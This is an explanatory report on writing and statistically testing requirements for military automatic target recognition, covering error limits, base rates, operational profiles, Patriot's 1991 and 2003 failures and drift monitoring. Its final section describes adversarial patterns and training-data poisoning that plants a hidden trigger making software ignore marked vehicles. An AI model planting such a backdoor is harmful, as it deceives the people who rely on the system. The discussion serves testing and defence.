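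Live firings are useful for checking the effects of conditions that other tests cannot reproduce. For example, they can show whether launch shock, heat or the speed of the final approach degrades the images that reach the software. Testers can record those images and compare them with a simulation of the same shot. A clear mismatch in even one firing is a reason to distrust the simulator for similar shots. Agreement in ten sunny firings is weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate, since it may still get shade wrong.

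The recordings also let testers run a retrained seeker on real approaches without firing another missile. But a seeker steers the missile, so once the new version would have turned differently from the old one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the new version's sensor would have picked up. A retrained seeker still needs new firings, for the same reason that DOT&E asks for operational testing of THAAD's software updates.

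Testers can collect most of the scenes without expending a missile. An aircraft can carry the seeker past vehicles in different places, seasons and weather while the testers record which object the seeker selects. As with the igniters, 299 independent passes without an error would support an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the error rate, if the testers drew the conditions at random from those expected in use. That limit would apply only to the part of the approach that the aircraft can fly before it has to turn away.

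## Writing testable requirements for automatic target recognition

Suppose the army now wants its drone to find tanks, and a draft contract says that the drone must "reliably identify enemy armour". No tester could pass or fail a drone against that requirement. Research on automatic target recognition (software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to target classes) often uses similar wording. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of recognition from radar images, lists "high detection rates with low false-alarm rates" among the field's aims. That wording is adequate for a research agenda, but a contract must specify the required rates as numbers.

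### From words to counts

"Identify" has several meanings. In *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, Dudgeon (1998) describes a common but not universal scheme in which classification separates broad classes such as tanks and trucks, recognition separates types such as the T-72 and the M1A1, and identification separates individual vehicles by serial number. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* mentions a program in which "identifying" a person meant establishing that they carried a large weapon rather than, say, a farm tool.

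For the drone, *detection* means reporting a listed target that is present, *classification* means assigning it to a broad class, and *identification* means naming its type. A *false alarm* is a reported target that matches no listed vehicle. A *misidentification* is a wrong class or type reported for a real vehicle. A bus reported as a tank is therefore both a false alarm and a misidentification.

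"Enemy" is not something the software can determine from the image if both sides own T-72s. The contract should list vehicle types and leave allegiance to other information. "Reliably" has to become a set of limits, for example:

| Failure | Counted against | Limit | Confidence | Smallest failure-free test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a listed vehicle | Listed vehicles within range and at least half visible | 5% | 90% | 45 vehicles |
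| False alarm | Area searched | 0.01 per km² | 95% | 300 km² |
| Labelling a civilian vehicle as armour | Civilian vehicles in view | 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 vehicles |
| Labelling a type that only friendly forces use as a listed type | Friendly vehicles in view | 1% | 99% | 459 vehicles |
| Naming the wrong type of armour | Listed vehicles detected | 10% | 90% | 22 vehicles |

The limits and confidence levels differ because the errors have different consequences. Confusing two models of enemy tank rarely matters much, while labelling a friendly vehicle as a target could get its crew killed. A single accuracy figure can't replace the table, because if one object in 1,000 is a target, software that never reports a target is 99.9% accurate.

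The denominators also differ for a practical reason. A tester can count the tanks on a range, but Dudgeon points out that an image has no obvious number of opportunities for a false alarm. Testers therefore usually count false alarms per square kilometre or per hour. A camera that looks towards the horizon covers no definite area of ground, so testers count its false alarms per hour, per frame or per square degree of view.

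### Who decides what counts as a failure

The counts also depend on scoring rules. The contract has to specify how close a reported position must be to the tank, and whether a burned-out tank still counts as a target. If one rock fools the software for a second of video, that could count as one false alarm or, if each frame is scored separately, 30. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes two useful exemptions. Testers may excuse a miss if the target was out of range or mostly hidden, and they may put some objects in a "don't care" class that has no effect on the score. However, if the contractor can add exemptions after the test, it may excuse missed tanks by claiming they were mostly hidden.

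The chapter makes the organisation that funds a program responsible for the list of targets. It warns that funders sometimes supply test vehicles that are not on their own list and then complain that the software did not report them. Under the Department of Defense manual, a working group that includes AI experts helps choose the metrics. The contract should also name someone to rule on doubtful cases, preferably someone who does not know which ruling would make the drone pass.

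### Thresholds and base rates

Recognition software usually gives each object a score and reports a target when the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also loses real targets. A *receiver operating characteristic curve* plots detection against false alarms as the threshold moves. (It is not the operating characteristic curve of an acceptance test.)

Suppose the drone sees a million objects, of which 1,000 are targets. Suppose also that the scores of targets and non-targets follow normal distributions with equal spread, far enough apart that one threshold detects 95% of targets while reporting 0.1% of non-targets. Moving that threshold gives:

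| Non-targets reported as targets | Targets detected | Correct reports | False reports | Share of reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 992 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| 0.01% | 85% | 845 | 100 | 11% |
| 0.001% | 68% | 681 | 10 | 1% |

Both of the software's error rates in the second row are very low, yet about half of the objects it reports as targets are not targets. Non-targets outnumber targets by 999 to one, so even a tiny error rate on non-targets produces about as many reports as the real targets do. If one object in ten were a target, only about 1% of the same software's reports would be wrong.

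A requirement such as "90% of reported targets must be real" is therefore untestable until the contract states how common targets are. On a test set with equal numbers of targets and non-targets, the software in the second row would score 99.9% on this measure (its precision). It is safer to set limits on the two error rates and calculate the share of false reports for each expected mix of targets and non-targets. Demonstrating the third row's false-alarm rate at 95% confidence would require testing about 30,000 independent non-targets without an error.

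The exact figures depend on the normal distributions. Dudgeon warns that real scores often have heavier tails, meaning more extreme values, so a normal model can understate false alarms. Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993), in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, found a similar trade-off in real radar images. Each of their system's three stages discarded some candidates. False alarms fell from about 30 per square kilometre to 3 and then 0.3, while detection of camouflaged targets fell from 82% to 75% and then 70%. Detection of uncamouflaged targets stayed at 100%, but the developers had trained the system on those targets.

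The user should choose the threshold, because the best setting depends on the mission. *Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty 2005), a study for the US Air Force, notes that a weapon searching a small area can accept a high false-alarm rate per square kilometre in order to detect more targets, but one searching a wide area cannot. The army still has to fix the threshold before the acceptance test. Otherwise the contractor could report detection at one threshold and false alarms at another, and pass a drone that does not meet both limits at any single threshold.

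### False alarms per square kilometre

If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of λ per square kilometre, the chance of seeing none in A square kilometres is e^(−λA). For a limit of 0.01 false alarms per square kilometre, this chance falls to 5% when A is 300. A drone that searches 300 independent square kilometres without a false alarm has therefore demonstrated a rate below 0.01 at 95% confidence. If one false alarm occurs, the required area increases to 474 square kilometres.

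The early radar result rested on much less data. Novak and colleagues had five square kilometres of background, so their final rate of 0.3 false alarms per square kilometre corresponds to one or two false alarms. The 95% upper bound is roughly one per square kilometre, three or four times the reported rate.

Flying over the same three square kilometres 100 times doesn't count as testing 300 square kilometres, because the software would either mistake the same barn for a target on every pass or never do so. Testers also have to know what was on the ground. *Definitions and Performance Measures* says that verifying a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre would mean establishing the truth about an area nearly the size of Connecticut, and calls this infeasible. The minimum test area is 3,000 square kilometres, but a system would then fail with a single false alarm. Connecticut's roughly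 14,000 would allow up to seven, giving a good system a realistic chance of passing.

The number of false alarms per square kilometre depends on how many non-targets the area contains. A recogniser that mistakes 0.1% of non-targets for targets produces 0.01 false alarms per square kilometre in terrain with ten non-targets per square kilometre, and 0.5 in a suburb with 500 parked cars per square kilometre. The contract should therefore state the kind of terrain alongside the false-alarm limit.

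### Twenty conditions

Terrain is one of many *operating conditions*, the factors that may affect performance. Others include range, weather, concealment and aspect, which is the side of the vehicle that faces the sensor. The vehicle also varies, since crews turn turrets, open hatches and attach fuel drums. A clause that states its conditions might read: "The drone misses fewer than 5% of listed vehicles, at 90% confidence, when they are two to four kilometres away, at least half visible and seen from any side, by day and without rain."

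Clutter, meaning objects that resemble targets, is harder to specify. *Definitions and Performance Measures* reports that nobody has found a fully satisfactory measure, because a scene that confuses one algorithm may be easy for another. A contract can instead specify a countable quantity, such as vehicles or buildings per square kilometre.

Five factors with three levels each give 243 combinations, so planners have to group them. Suppose they group them into 20 conditions and want to show, with 95% confidence for each condition, that the failure probability is below 1 in 100. Each condition then needs 299 trials without a failure, for a total of 5,980 trials.

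That is enough if the army will accept the drone only when it passes in every condition, because a drone that is bad in one condition still has to get through that condition's 299 trials. If the army will instead approve the drone for whichever conditions it passes, a drone that just misses the requirement in all 20 has a 5% chance of passing each test, and so a 64% chance of being approved for at least one condition. To make all 20 claims jointly at 95% confidence, the testers can divide the 5% risk by 20, which raises the number of failure-free trials needed to 597 per condition, or about 11,900 in total.

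The all-or-nothing rule often rejects good drones. A drone with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 in every condition, a tenth of the limit, would complete all 5,980 trials without a failure only about one time in 400. If the testers allow up to three failures in 773 trials per condition, the same drone passes all 20 tests about 85% of the time, but the total rises to 15,460 trials.

A limit on the average failure probability takes far fewer trials to demonstrate. If trials are drawn at random from all 20 conditions in proportion to their use, 299 trials without a failure support a claim that the average is below 1 in 100. But a drone that fails 10% of the time in fog and never elsewhere averages 0.5% if the conditions are equally common, so it meets the limit even though its failure rate in fog is ten times higher than the limit. A sensible contract might combine a strict limit on the average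 with looser limits for each condition. For example, 59 trials without a failure in each of the 20 conditions, or 1,180 in total, would rule out a failure probability of 5% or more in any of them under the all-or-nothing rule.

### Standard and extended operating conditions

Researchers have long separated easy test conditions from hard ones. Their main benchmark is MSTAR, a public set of images of ten types of military vehicle, which American defence laboratories collected in the 1990s with synthetic aperture radar (radar that builds a detailed image from echoes along a flight path). Under the *standard operating condition*, the software trains on images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and is tested on images taken at 15 degrees. *Extended operating conditions* involve larger changes, such as in the angle, the vehicle's configuration or the amount of noise.

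Labels such as "extended operating conditions" are not fully standardized. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, note more than 50 different set-ups of MSTAR. According to the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), the variety of set-ups prevents direct comparison of many algorithms, and developers know the test targets in advance. A contract requirement that a system "passes under extended operating conditions" would therefore be as vague as a requirement that it works "reliably".

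Liu and colleagues built a larger benchmark with 40 types of civilian vehicle, five kinds of scene and official test sets for changes in scene, angle and sensor. Developers now use it routinely. *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (2026), for example, evaluates a new radar model on one standard test set and five extended ones.

On the new benchmark, a good standard score is a poor guide to performance in unfamiliar scenes. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on images from two simple scenes. It identified 96.8% of vehicles correctly in unused images from those scenes, but 22.8% in three cluttered scenes it had not seen. One cause is that the network had learned the background. When Shaya blacked out the vehicles in MSTAR, a network trained on what remained identified the vehicle type correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Showing the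 network only the vehicle raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background accounts for only part of the drop.

Shaya also varied the angle while holding the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Training on more angles did not help unless one of them was closer to the test angle. A contract could state the largest permitted gap between training and test angles and require test scenes from places where the developer collected no data. Testers could also black out the vehicles in the test images. If the software still identifies them, it is relying on cues that may be absent in a war.

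### A civil case: laser scans in rain and at long range

Patel and Jung's tests of car detection in laser (LiDAR) scans show how a limit on wrong detections can fail when conditions change. Their software combines four networks and rejects detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The limit applied to the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames. They chose the threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and used it unchanged in another, such as rain. The limit could then hold or fail, or the data could be inconclusive.

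Thresholds set at near range or in clear weather often failed to meet the 10% limit when applied at far range or in rain. At far range, the software was worse at separating right from wrong detections. In rain, it separated them about as well as in clear weather, and the threshold accepted nearly the same fraction of each. But wrong detections rose from 33% to 42% of all detections, and their average share of accepted detections rose from 9% to 17%. Much of the increase among accepted detections is the base-rate effect again, although wrong detections were also distributed differently across frames. The rainy recordings also came from different places and traffic conditions, so rain may not be the cause.

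As before, almost every comparison becomes unsettled if each recording counts as one trial. An acceptance test also needs "unsettled" as a third verdict besides pass and fail, because otherwise an official may read "no evidence of failure in rain" as a pass. Patel and Jung recommend treating an unsettled condition as unverified and recording more data under that condition. Where the system clearly fails to meet the limit, the options include a new threshold, an additional safeguard or a restriction on use.

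With the stricter limit of 1%, some thresholds did carry over, but they accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. Software can meet a limit on wrong detections by reporting almost nothing, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no errors. Patel and Jung therefore call for a limit on missed objects as well, under the same conditions.

### Unknown objects and declining to answer

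Some vehicles in a war will not be on any list of target types. Software that must choose a listed type will mislabel them all, so many systems can also answer "unknown". Novak and colleagues compared each object with stored images of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer, and classified it as clutter if no match reached a minimum score. In their *confusion matrix*, a table of true classes against reported ones, 14% of the background objects that reached this stage were still classified as personnel carriers. The rule also rejected 16% of the camouflaged howitzers as clutter.

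A listed vehicle can be nearly as unfamiliar to the software as an unlisted one if the developer has few images of it. Shaya trained a network on images at the test angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. When the training images of those few were 45 degrees from the test angle, the network identified them correctly only 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had images at the test angle. It mostly mistook them for types that did have such images. Adding data on some vehicles can therefore make the software worse on others, and an average over all types may not show the decline.

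The contract needs a separate error limit for objects not on the target list, tested on vehicles the developer has not seen, including some chosen because they resemble targets. A pass covers only objects like those the testers chose, so it does not show how the software will perform against decoys an enemy picks to fool it.

The requirement should also limit how often the drone may answer "unknown". If the drone declines to classify a tank, the army still doesn't know that the tank is there, so the test should count this as a miss unless an analyst will examine the object. If an analyst will, the contract can allow as many declined cases as the analyst has time to examine. Testers should report errors both as a share of all vehicles and as a share of those the drone classified. If it declines 900 of 1,000 civilian vehicles and labels one of the other 100 as armour, the error rate is 0.1%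 across all the vehicles and 1% across those it classified.

### Human confirmation

A crew member who checks each reported target can remove many false alarms. The second row of the threshold table has 950 correct and 999 false reports. If the crew member confirms 95% of the real targets and wrongly confirms 10% of the others, about 902 correct and 100 false reports remain. Raising the threshold to get the same 100 false reports would leave only 845 correct ones. However, checking the reports requires the crew member to look at 1,949 images.

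Dougherty found in 2005 that false-alarm rates from a single radar pass were up to 100 times too high for screening everything one Global Hawk surveillance drone could photograph. Analysts could not have checked all the reports in time. Dougherty regarded target recognition as an aid to human judgment, not a substitute for it. Current software is much better, but analysts can still be overloaded if an army buys more drones.

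The operator's 10% error rate also has to be measured on civilian vehicles that the software has mislabelled as armour, because those are the only civilian vehicles the operator sees. A lorry carrying a long pipe may look like armour to the operator too, so an error rate measured on ordinary lorries would be too optimistic. The Department of Defense manual requires an evaluation of the human and the machine together, including whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The drone's requirements table therefore needs another row for civilian vehicles that the software labels as armour and the operator then confirms, tested under realistic time pressure.

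Such trials are slow, and approval from an ethics board can take up to a year, according to *Definitions and Performance Measures*. Unlike frozen software, operators also remember scenes from earlier tests. A crew that has already seen the lorry with the pipe will probably recognise it, so each retest needs new scenes or new operators.

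## Whether test conditions represent wartime inputs

A drone can meet every limit in its contract and still fail far more often in a war than in the test, because the war will present clear scenes, smoke, snow and towns in different proportions.

### The operational profile

John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories developed the idea of an operational profile in software reliability engineering. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, defined the profile as a specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. In their acceptance test, the buyer and the supplier agree on a profile, and the buyer draws test runs from it at random. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a systematic way to determine a profile.

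Nobody can list every image a drone might record, so planners divide the inputs into conditions and give each condition a weight w, its share of all demands. Since p is the total probability of the inputs on which the component fails, it is also a weighted average of the failure probabilities in each condition:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … 

Suppose a classifier fails on 0.1% of clear scenes and 5% of smoky ones. If 10% of test scenes are smoky, the overall failure probability p is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. If half of wartime scenes are smoky, p is 2.55%, more than four times as high.

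Wiesbrock gives a civilian example, in which software recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. Both counted correctly, but a German customer would experience an accuracy of 90.7%, given the proportions of cats and dogs in Germany.

### How far p can move

Let T(x) be the chance of input x in the test, W(x) its chance in the war, and F(x) 1 if the component fails on x and 0 otherwise. Then p in the war is the sum of W(x) × F(x) over all inputs. If no input is more than r times as likely in the war as in the test, each term is at most r × T(x) × F(x), and so

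p in war ≤ r × p in test

In the smoke example, each smoky scene is five times as likely in the war as in the test, so r is 5 and the bound is 2.95%, not far above the true 2.55%. This assumes that wartime smoke looks like the smoke in the test. If it is thicker, r has to be higher.

A second bound uses the *total variation distance* between the two profiles:

d = ½ Σ |W(x) − T(x)|

The total variation distance d between the test and wartime profiles is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. The inputs on which the component fails are one such set, so the failure probability p differs between test and war by at most d. In the smoke example d is 0.4, so a p of 0.59% in the test could be as high as 40.59% in the war. This bound is very loose here, but nobody can tighten it in general without knowing which inputs make the component fail. If the classifier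 failed on every smoky scene and no others, p would rise from 10% in the test to 50% in the war, a difference of exactly d.

To support a claim of 1 in 10,000 by this second route, the army would have to know the wartime profile to within about 1 in 10,000, even if the test had shown that p was zero. If the true share of smoke were half, estimating that share alone so precisely, at 95% confidence, would take about 96 million randomly chosen wartime scenes.

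The first bound is easier to meet. If r is 2, the testers have to show that p in the test is below 1 in 20,000, which takes about 60,000 trials without a failure. But r is infinite if the war contains even one input that the test could not have produced. A combined bound covers this case by stating that if a share ε of wartime inputs falls outside the limit r, p in the war is at most r × p in the test, plus ε.

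### Patriot in 1991

The timing fault in the Patriot air-defence system, which contributed to 28 deaths in Saudi Arabia, arose from inputs its designers had not expected. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office's official inquiry, found that the designers had built Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected batteries to operate for only a few hours at each site and then move to avoid detection.

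In the Gulf War, batteries generally stayed in permanent positions and faced Scud missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. Both changes made the fault worse. The computer lost a little precision when it converted its clock reading for use in tracking calculations. This shifted the area in which the radar looked for the target, in proportion to the running time and the target's speed:

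| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift for a Scud (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After the Patriot system had run continuously for about 20 hours, the Scud would fall outside the area its radar searched. This error was proportional to the target's speed and the system's running time, so for an aircraft flying at twice the speed of sound, tracked after four hours, the search area would have shifted by only about 11 metres. Thousands of successful trials under those conditions would have provided almost no evidence about whether the system could track a Scud after 100 hours.

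On 11 February 1991, two weeks before the deaths, the Army received Israeli field recordings that exposed the fault, showing a 20% shift after eight hours of operation. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries that long. They released corrected software on 16 February and, on 21 February, warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. The correction reached the base on 26 February, the day after the Scud hit. Restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have prevented the large shifts. The Army later ran an endurance test to look for other problems with long running times.

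### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the system operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

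Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. At that rate, a test with 100 friendly flights would have a 99.5% chance of no losses. The board estimated that Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low error probability per observation could lead to deaths.

One of the aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew's training had also focused on generic threats, with too little attention to Iraqi ones or to false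 alarms. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The wrong profile was only part of the cause. The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's electronic query, had a fault. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification mode, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Defense Science Board noted that the main identification system had performed poorly in many exercises, so the military already had evidence of that problem from fairly realistic conditions and had not fixed it.

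The broad criteria had some justification, because an army that does not know its next enemy has reason to prepare for every missile that enemy could buy. Narrower criteria would have suited the war in Iraq better, but they would have needed revision for each new war.

### Recognition in unfamiliar scenes

Recent measurements on radar images show how much a change of scene can affect the accuracy of learned software. ATRNet-STAR, the benchmark of civilian vehicles, offers two ways to divide the same 97,375 images into training and test sets. Shaya's network identified 90.8% of the test vehicles when the images were divided at random, but only 22.8% when they were divided by scene.

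The network in the second test trained on about 40% fewer images, but that can't explain most of the gap, since it did well on held-out images from the scenes it trained on. A tester who randomly sampled the developer's image collection would probably get a result like the first test's, even if the army planned to use the software somewhere new.

Training on more radar images of other kinds did not solve the problem. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, and it identified 16.8% of vehicles in the new scenes. On the random division, it still identified 67.5% with the vehicles blacked out, compared with 63.3% for Shaya's main network, so it relied on the background even more. Shaya trained each network with only one procedure and warns that their ranking in new scenes may depend on that procedure.

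These figures do not predict the drone's error rate. Telling 40 types of civilian vehicle apart is harder than telling civilian vehicles from military ones, and camera images differ from radar images. Recognition software should also be able to handle changes other than a new scene, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* lists unseen imaging conditions and different sensors among them.

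### Building a profile from exercises and past wars

Planners can start by counting how often each condition occurred in records of exercises and earlier wars. They also need to know how often conditions occur together. If snow and palm trees each appear in 20% of scenes, multiplying the two rates predicts both in 4% of scenes, which is too high because the two rarely appear together.

The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes *usage models* for software whose inputs depend on what happened before. A usage model lists the states a system can be in and the probability of each move from one state to another, so testers can generate whole missions instead of isolated images. Tests based on a usage model for Patriot that included "still running after 20 hours" as a state could have revealed the timing fault.

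Wiesbrock's method is designed for environments with too many combinations to list. The modeller describes the environment as a tree of features, such as weather, track type and signals, and gives each feature frequencies. Simple rules describe how features depend on one another, for example that high-speed railway lines have longer and straighter sections than urban ones. An algorithm turns these frequencies and rules into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities from which testers can draw random test cases.

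The method makes a large profile easier to write down and check, but its accuracy depends on the frequencies the modeller supplies. In the railway demonstration, Wiesbrock assumes that several features are uniformly distributed and ignores dependencies between moving vehicles. A research project used an early version to generate test scenes for object detection, but Wiesbrock says the next step is a detailed trial on a concrete AI system and a comparison with conventional testing. The frequencies would also be harder to estimate for a future war, because armies have no records of it comparable to the records railway operators have of their tracks.

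A small log adds sampling error. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) proposes using a range of starting beliefs about how often each condition occurs and carrying the resulting uncertainty into the reliability claim. Suppose 20 of 200 logged scenes contain smoke and the starting belief is given the weight of two extra scenes. The estimated share of scenes with smoke is then between 9.9% and 10.9%, depending on the starting belief. This range doesn't account for chance variation in the log, or for the possibility that smoke was much less common in the exercise than it will be in the war.

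Past wars can also be a poor guide to wartime inputs. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing found that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had declined. The Scud attacks of 1991, at the start of that period, probably helped shape the training, but in 2003 friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

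### Reweighting results

If the army gets a better profile after the test, it can often reuse the results. Wiesbrock proposes assigning each old test case to a condition and weighting each condition's failure rate by that condition's expected share in use. Suppose the testers ran 9,000 clear scenes with nine failures and 1,000 smoky ones with 50. The raw failure rate is 0.59%. If half the scenes in use are expected to be smoky, the weighted estimate is 2.55%.

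The new estimate is less precise than the number of trials suggests, because half of it depends on only 1,000 smoky scenes. The 10,000 reweighted trials estimate p about as precisely as 2,100 trials drawn from the wartime mix would. The testers therefore have to recalculate the confidence bound as well. (They can also oversample difficult scenes on purpose and reweight afterwards, to find rare failures faster.)

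Reweighting cannot help with a condition that has no trials. It can also fail if the conditions are too broad. If the test used thin smoke and wartime smoke is thick, the calculation still uses the failure rate for thin smoke, whatever weight "smoke" is given. Wiesbrock recommends dividing conditions until the failure rate is roughly constant within each, but concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources.

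### Testing for a range of profiles

The army can require the claim to hold for every wartime profile it considers plausible, instead of guessing one. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out how to do this for systems such as nuclear reactor protection. If the trials produce no failures in any condition, a conservative upper bound on the failure probability p is the largest value of w/n among the conditions, multiplied by ln(1/α), which is about 3 at 95% confidence. Here w is a condition's share of wartime inputs and n is the number of trials in that condition.

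In one example, 3,000 trials without a failure cover five conditions, with only six trials in the rarest. If each condition is as common in use as in the test, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is 0.1%. If the rarest condition rises from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, the exact bound rises to 4%. Adding 300 failure-free trials in that condition beforehand would have kept the bound to about 0.22%. Adding 300 in each of the five conditions would have kept it at 0.1%, provided no condition's share rose by more than ten percentage points.

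The same formula works if planners know only a ceiling on each condition's share. For the drone's limit of 1 in 1,000, with 20 conditions and 95% confidence, the approximate numbers of failure-free trials are:

| Assumption about the wartime profile | Trials per condition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each condition has exactly a 5% share | 150 | 3,000 |
| No condition has more than a 25% share | 750 | 15,000 |
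| Any mix of the 20 conditions is possible | 3,000 | 60,000 |

Planning for any mix takes 20 times as many trials as planning for a known profile. The ceiling of 25% is a reasonable compromise if the army can defend it, but the longer test increases the producer's risk. A classifier with a tenth of the permitted failure probability would complete all 15,000 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time.

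### Monitoring and limits on use

Once the drone is in service, the army can compare the drone's real inputs with the test profile. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. *Feature drift* is a change in how often different inputs occur, such as smoke appearing more often. *Concept drift* is a change in the relation between an input and the correct answer. For example, soldiers might start travelling in ordinary farm lorries, so an image of a farm lorry would no longer reliably indicate a civilian vehicle.

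Large feature drift is easy to detect because detecting it doesn't require knowing each vehicle's true class. A few dozen images would be enough to show that smoke had risen from 10% to 50% of scenes. Small changes are much harder to detect. If a new kind of vehicle appears in 1 in 10,000 images, the army needs about 30,000 independent images to have a 95% chance of capturing it at least once. Detecting concept drift usually requires correct labels, which may be scarce in combat.

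*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) gives some civilian evidence for intervening only when the data or the model's reliability has changed. In its analysis of 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018, this approach kept reliability steadier than retraining on a fixed schedule and cost much less. The result may not carry over to war, because a lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, while an army may never learn who was in a destroyed lorry.

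Monitoring also requires equipment and a plan for acting on the results. Musa and Ackerman recommended building usage meters into products and encouraging customers to report even minor failures, because calculating a failure rate requires counts of both usage and failures. In 1991 Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders left external ones unused because they feared the recorders could shut the system down. The Israeli recorders supplied the warning, but the correction came too late. The army could decide beforehand which changes will restrict the drone's use until testers have examined them. Retraining is a slower response because the new version needs its own acceptance test.

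The army can also limit the drone to conditions in which it has passed testing. In the smoke example, a ban on use in smoke would reduce p from 2.55% to 0.1%, but the army could not use the drone for half the war. The ban works only if the crew or the software can recognise smoke reliably. If they miss one smoky scene in ten, p across the scenes in which the drone still operates is about 0.55%, more than five times the figure for clear scenes. Some limits are easier to enforce. For example, a timer could have restarted each Patriot computer every few hours, regardless of what the enemy did.

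### A war that nobody has fought

One objection to all these remedies is that no operational profile exists for a future war. When the army accepts the drone, the army may not know which enemy it will fight, or in which country or season, and an enemy may deliberately change the inputs. Even for products already in use, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that records are incomplete and that a public dataset is only a proxy until someone establishes how it relates to actual use.

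Every test assumes some mix of inputs, called a profile, whether or not anyone writes it down. A test with equal numbers of clear and smoky scenes estimates the failure probability p for a war in which half the scenes are smoky. Stating the profile at least lets a commander see and challenge that assumption. Wiesbrock suggests making the profile part of the requirements, and reports that in earlier experiments even rough models of the profile worked significantly better than test sets designed to cover combinations of features.

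The army can also have testers report a separate failure probability for each condition, and the commander can weight these probabilities once the war's location and season are known. Until then, upper limits on each condition's assumed share of wartime inputs offer some protection against misjudging the mix.

These replies work only for conditions that someone thought to list. They would not have helped with Patriot's 100-hour run if nobody had considered running time. How much this matters depends on the claim. If nobody listed the conditions behind 1% of wartime inputs, those inputs can raise p by as much as one percentage point. The component might still meet a 5% limit on missed tanks, but the same 1% could produce ten times the permitted number of civilian vehicles labelled as military.

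## Failures that an adversary causes

Every calculation so far treats wartime inputs as random draws from some profile, even if nobody knows which one. An enemy instead chooses inputs to make the drone fail, so a failure that almost never happens by chance can happen on nearly every attack.

### Why clean random trials do not rule out a reliable attack

Suppose testers show the drone 3 million randomly drawn images of tanks and it finds the tank in every one. By the rule of three, they can claim with 95% confidence that the failure region, the set of inputs on which the drone fails, has a total weight below 1 in a million under the test profile. They can't claim that the region is empty, because even if its weight is 1 in 10 million, a test of this length has a 74% chance of producing no failure.

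Suppose the region consists of tanks with a particular pattern on the turret. Dirt and shadow produce that pattern in 1 image in 10 million, but an enemy who discovers it can paint it on every tank. The drone then misses nearly all of them. The testers' claim is still true, because it covers only tanks drawn at random from the test profile. The bound p times r, where r is the largest factor by which any input becomes more common in the war, doesn't help either, because r is at least 10 million here and the bound therefore allows a failure on every tank.

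If the enemy paints a share a of the tanks and the pattern works with probability s, the overall probability of a miss is

p = (1 − a) × p₀ + a × s

where p₀ is the failure probability on unpainted tanks. Random testing limits only p₀. If the pattern works 90% of the time, painting about 1 tank in 18 is enough to reach the contract's 5% limit on misses, even if p₀ is zero.

Tampering with the training data can create a failure region that has zero probability under the test profile. For example, someone might alter the data so that the finished software ignores any vehicle with a certain mark. If no vehicle in the test profile has that mark, p under that profile can be zero, and even 3 billion random trials drawn from it would not expose the fault.

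### Four causes of rare failures

| Cause | Example | What determines how often it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural rare input | A tank half-buried by a landslide | Chance |
| Deception of the sensor | Camouflage nets, decoys, jamming | The enemy's equipment and habits |
| Input optimised against the model | A printed pattern that a person would notice but not be fooled by | The enemy's access to the model, skill and effort |
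| Corrupted training data | A mark that makes a vehicle disappear from the results | Whoever tampered with the data, and when the enemy displays the mark |

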